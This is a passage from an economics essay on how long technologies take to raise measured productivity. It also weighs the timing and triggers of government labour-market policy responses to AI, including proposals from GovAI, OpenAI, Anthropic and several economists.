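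The people who adopt a technology also have some control over the delay. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a supplier has to pay a one-off cost to introduce a new production method in a country, and this cost falls relative to the method's value as the method ages. Suppose that the cost starts at (1 + b) times the value, where b measures the barriers to adoption, and that the ratio falls at a rate of g a year. In simplified form, the supplier waits until cost and value are equal:

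(1 + b) × e^(−g × delay) = 1, so delay = ln(1 + b) ÷ g

If the method initially costs twice what it is worth (b = 1) and g is 5 per cent, the delay is 14 years. If a government halves b, perhaps by training engineers or simplifying permits, the delay falls to 8 years. Central banks have less control over their lags, though they can shorten them a little by signalling their plans. Friedman's argument is not a reason for a government to avoid reducing b, because earlier productivity gains are useful whether or not they coincide with a slump.

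### The technologies that did not pay off

Economists who study interest rates can include every rate change, whether or not it worked, but those who study technologies usually start with the ones that spread. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries, and assumed that these were representative of everything invented in the period. They did not know of any more comprehensive data, but the assumption is hard to believe, because a technology that failed in most countries would have left little data and would not have been chosen.

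Suppose that ten technologies look as promising as electricity, and that three of them raise productivity after forty years while the other seven never do. A historian who studies only those three will conclude that such technologies take forty years to raise productivity, which is true only of the ones that succeed. When one of the ten is in its twentieth year and has produced no gain, the chance that it will ever raise productivity is still only three in ten.

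Nuclear power shows how this reasoning can mislead. In the 1950s many people expected it to make electricity extremely cheap. By WIPO's figures, it reached 1 per cent of the French market only six years after its introduction, while solar panels took 25 years to do the same in Germany. Nuclear power became an important source of electricity, but it never made electricity so cheap that manufacturers redesigned their factories around it, as they had with electric motors. In 1975 someone could reasonably have argued that these gains were merely late.

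### Can anyone refute "the lag is not over"?

Someone who blames every missing gain on a lag cannot be proved wrong. Syverson comes close to this position in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group. He warns that even if measured productivity growth stayed slow after firms had widely adopted AI, this would not show that AI was having no effect, because the productivity J-curve can hide true gains for more than a decade. He is right about the measurement, but it means that fast growth would seem to confirm the J-curve even though slow growth cannot count against it.

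Years without a productivity gain are some evidence against a technology, provided that the person predicting the gain says how long the lag might be. Suppose that half of all promising technologies eventually raise productivity, and that the successful ones are equally likely to start doing so in any of the first eighty years. After ten years, an eighth of the successful ones would already have raised productivity.

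| Years without a gain | Chance that a gain will still come |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 20% |

If every success came within twenty years instead, ten years without a gain would lower the chance to 33 per cent. People who predict a short lag therefore take a bigger risk of being wrong, and deserve more credit if they are right.

Some other observations would count against the lag explanation much sooner:

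- Early adopters that reorganised thoroughly are no more productive than similar firms ten years later. Some cotton mills gained from electricity, and large firms from computers, well before national productivity growth picked up.
- Firms use the technology widely but spend little on training and redesign. Without that investment, there would be no hidden gain to wait for.
- The investment stops growing quickly, yet measured productivity does not rise. By then the J-curve should no longer be hiding any growth.
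- Firms try the technology and then give it up, even though its price has fallen.

The comparison between firms is probably the most useful, because researchers can make it long before the national figures are clear. But well-managed firms often adopt early and would have done better anyway, so finding that adopters are ahead is weaker evidence for the technology than finding that they aren't is against it.

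A technology can also bring real gains that never appear in the national accounts. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong imagines Amazon adding an AI model, with its data centres and programmers, to the warehouses and trucks it already needs. Customers find shopping easier, but Amazon uses more resources to sell the same product, so measured productivity falls. More time would not correct the measurement, because the accounts leave out the added convenience.

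DeLong also points out that faster writing creates more to read. If a worker who used to spend 60 per cent of her time writing and 40 per cent reading can now write three times as fast, the same writing takes 20 per cent of her time. But if everyone else writes three times as much, her reading takes 120 per cent. By this arithmetic, only people who spent more than three-quarters of their time writing save time. The calculation is too pessimistic, since people can skip most of what they receive or have AI summarise it, but the loss it describes could last as long as the technology does. DeLong still expects measured gains eventually, once AI makes possible new things people will pay for.

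### Acting before the effects are clear

Friedman's reasoning applies most directly to governments deciding how to help workers whose jobs AI changes or replaces. Governments do not know when the effects will come or how large they will be, and help that comes at the wrong time may be wasted. Proposals for this help differ mainly in what governments should wait for before providing it.

Congress has so far concentrated on gathering information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, whose main aims are better data and more training. Built In (2025) quotes a statement in support of one of the bills that "good policy starts with good data".

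The data may never be good enough, though. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Built In reports that employers attributed 48,414 job cuts to AI in 2025 through October, while Yale researchers found practically no effect on jobs. Firms may prefer to blame AI for layoffs when they had hired too many people, or to avoid mentioning AI when it did replace workers.

Waiting also lengthens the inside lag, which matters most if job losses come suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. If AI follows that pattern, few losses may appear in the data until many people need help at once.

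Some people want to act on forecasts instead. The think tank Third Way argues in its *AI Disruption Plan* that disruption is coming and that the United States should modernise training and the safety net before it arrives. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects that nobody knows which workers will need the help. Congress might subsidise training for radiologists who turn out not to need it, or support early-career workers when mid-career workers are the ones in trouble.

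This objection is strong against help for particular occupations but weaker against repairs that would be useful in any recession. A state can replace the old computers it uses to pay unemployment benefits without knowing whether AI or a banking crisis will cause the next wave of claims. For larger decisions, the uncertainty is harder to avoid. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) call the nature, timing and size of the changes from AI highly uncertain, and they work through different combinations of faster growth, job losses and inequality instead of relying on one forecast.

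Governments could also decide on the measures now and let them begin when an indicator crosses a threshold. This option is closest to Friedman's 1948 plan, and unemployment benefits already worked partly this way in 2009. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Wage insurance pays people part of their lost pay if they have to take a lower-paid job. OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory.

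In its Economic Policy Framework, the AI company Anthropic (2026) warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour, and it matches its recommendations to the severity of unemployment. The table draws on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and on a summary in Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
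| 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, easier licensing rules, savings accounts that can hold shares in AI companies |
| 10% | Longer and automatic unemployment insurance, retraining, help for particular sectors |
| Above historical peaks | Payments that move towards a universal basic income; taxes that shift from work to consumption, capital gains and AI use |

Both companies would benefit if the public worried less about their products' effect on jobs. This is a reason to examine the details, but it does not make the idea wrong.

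The choice of indicator is difficult. OpenAI's thresholds refer to disruption caused by AI, so somebody would have to separate job losses caused by AI from other job losses, which is the problem GovAI raised. Overall unemployment avoids this problem, and statisticians publish it every month and revise it much less than productivity. But it rises for many reasons other than AI. It was 5.2 per cent in September 1996, in the middle of a boom, and it reached 10 per cent in 2009 and more than 14 per cent in 2020.

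Unemployment can also miss real damage. Suppose that 160 million people are in the labour force and 8 million of them, or 5 per cent, are unemployed. AI then displaces 2 million more, of whom 1.5 million give up looking for work. Statisticians count only people who are looking, so the unemployment rate becomes

8.5 million ÷ 158.5 million = 5.4%

instead of 6.25 per cent. Anthropic recognises this and suggests that governments also watch participation in the labour force, underemployment, wages and workers' share of national income. With more indicators there are more ways to notice a problem, but also more room to argue about whether a threshold has been reached, and that argument would bring back some of the delay that a trigger should remove.

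A trigger also cannot shorten the outside lag. A benefit payment helps within weeks, but a retraining course that starts when unemployment reaches 10 per cent may not produce its first graduates until a year or two later. GovAI doubts that training and similar support could grow fast enough if AI's effects came quickly. Brookings points out that the proposals under discussion work on very different time scales.

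In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes two schemes because she thinks AI's effects on employment are too uncertain for one. If AI causes only short spells of unemployment, displaced workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If it causes large and lasting joblessness, an income guarantee would matter more. But officials would have to tell which case they were facing, which is as hard for them as for the Federal Reserve.

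Others prefer general policies to special measures for AI. The Argument calls for ordinary automatic stabilisers to be ready for any shock. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) argues that blaming technology distracts from employers' excessive power, and that better social insurance, stronger unions and low unemployment would protect workers best.

The case for a general trigger is strong for unemployment benefits. Workers need the money whatever the cause, and if AI's job losses do come in recessions, a measure triggered by any recession will cover them too. The measure also ends automatically when unemployment falls, which addresses Friedman's worry about officials who are slow to reverse a decision. A new tax on AI use, by contrast, makes sense only if AI is the cause, and an automatic threshold of 10 per cent unemployment would have imposed it in 2009. Congress would do better to prepare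 such a law in advance and vote on it when the cause is clearer, even though voting takes time.
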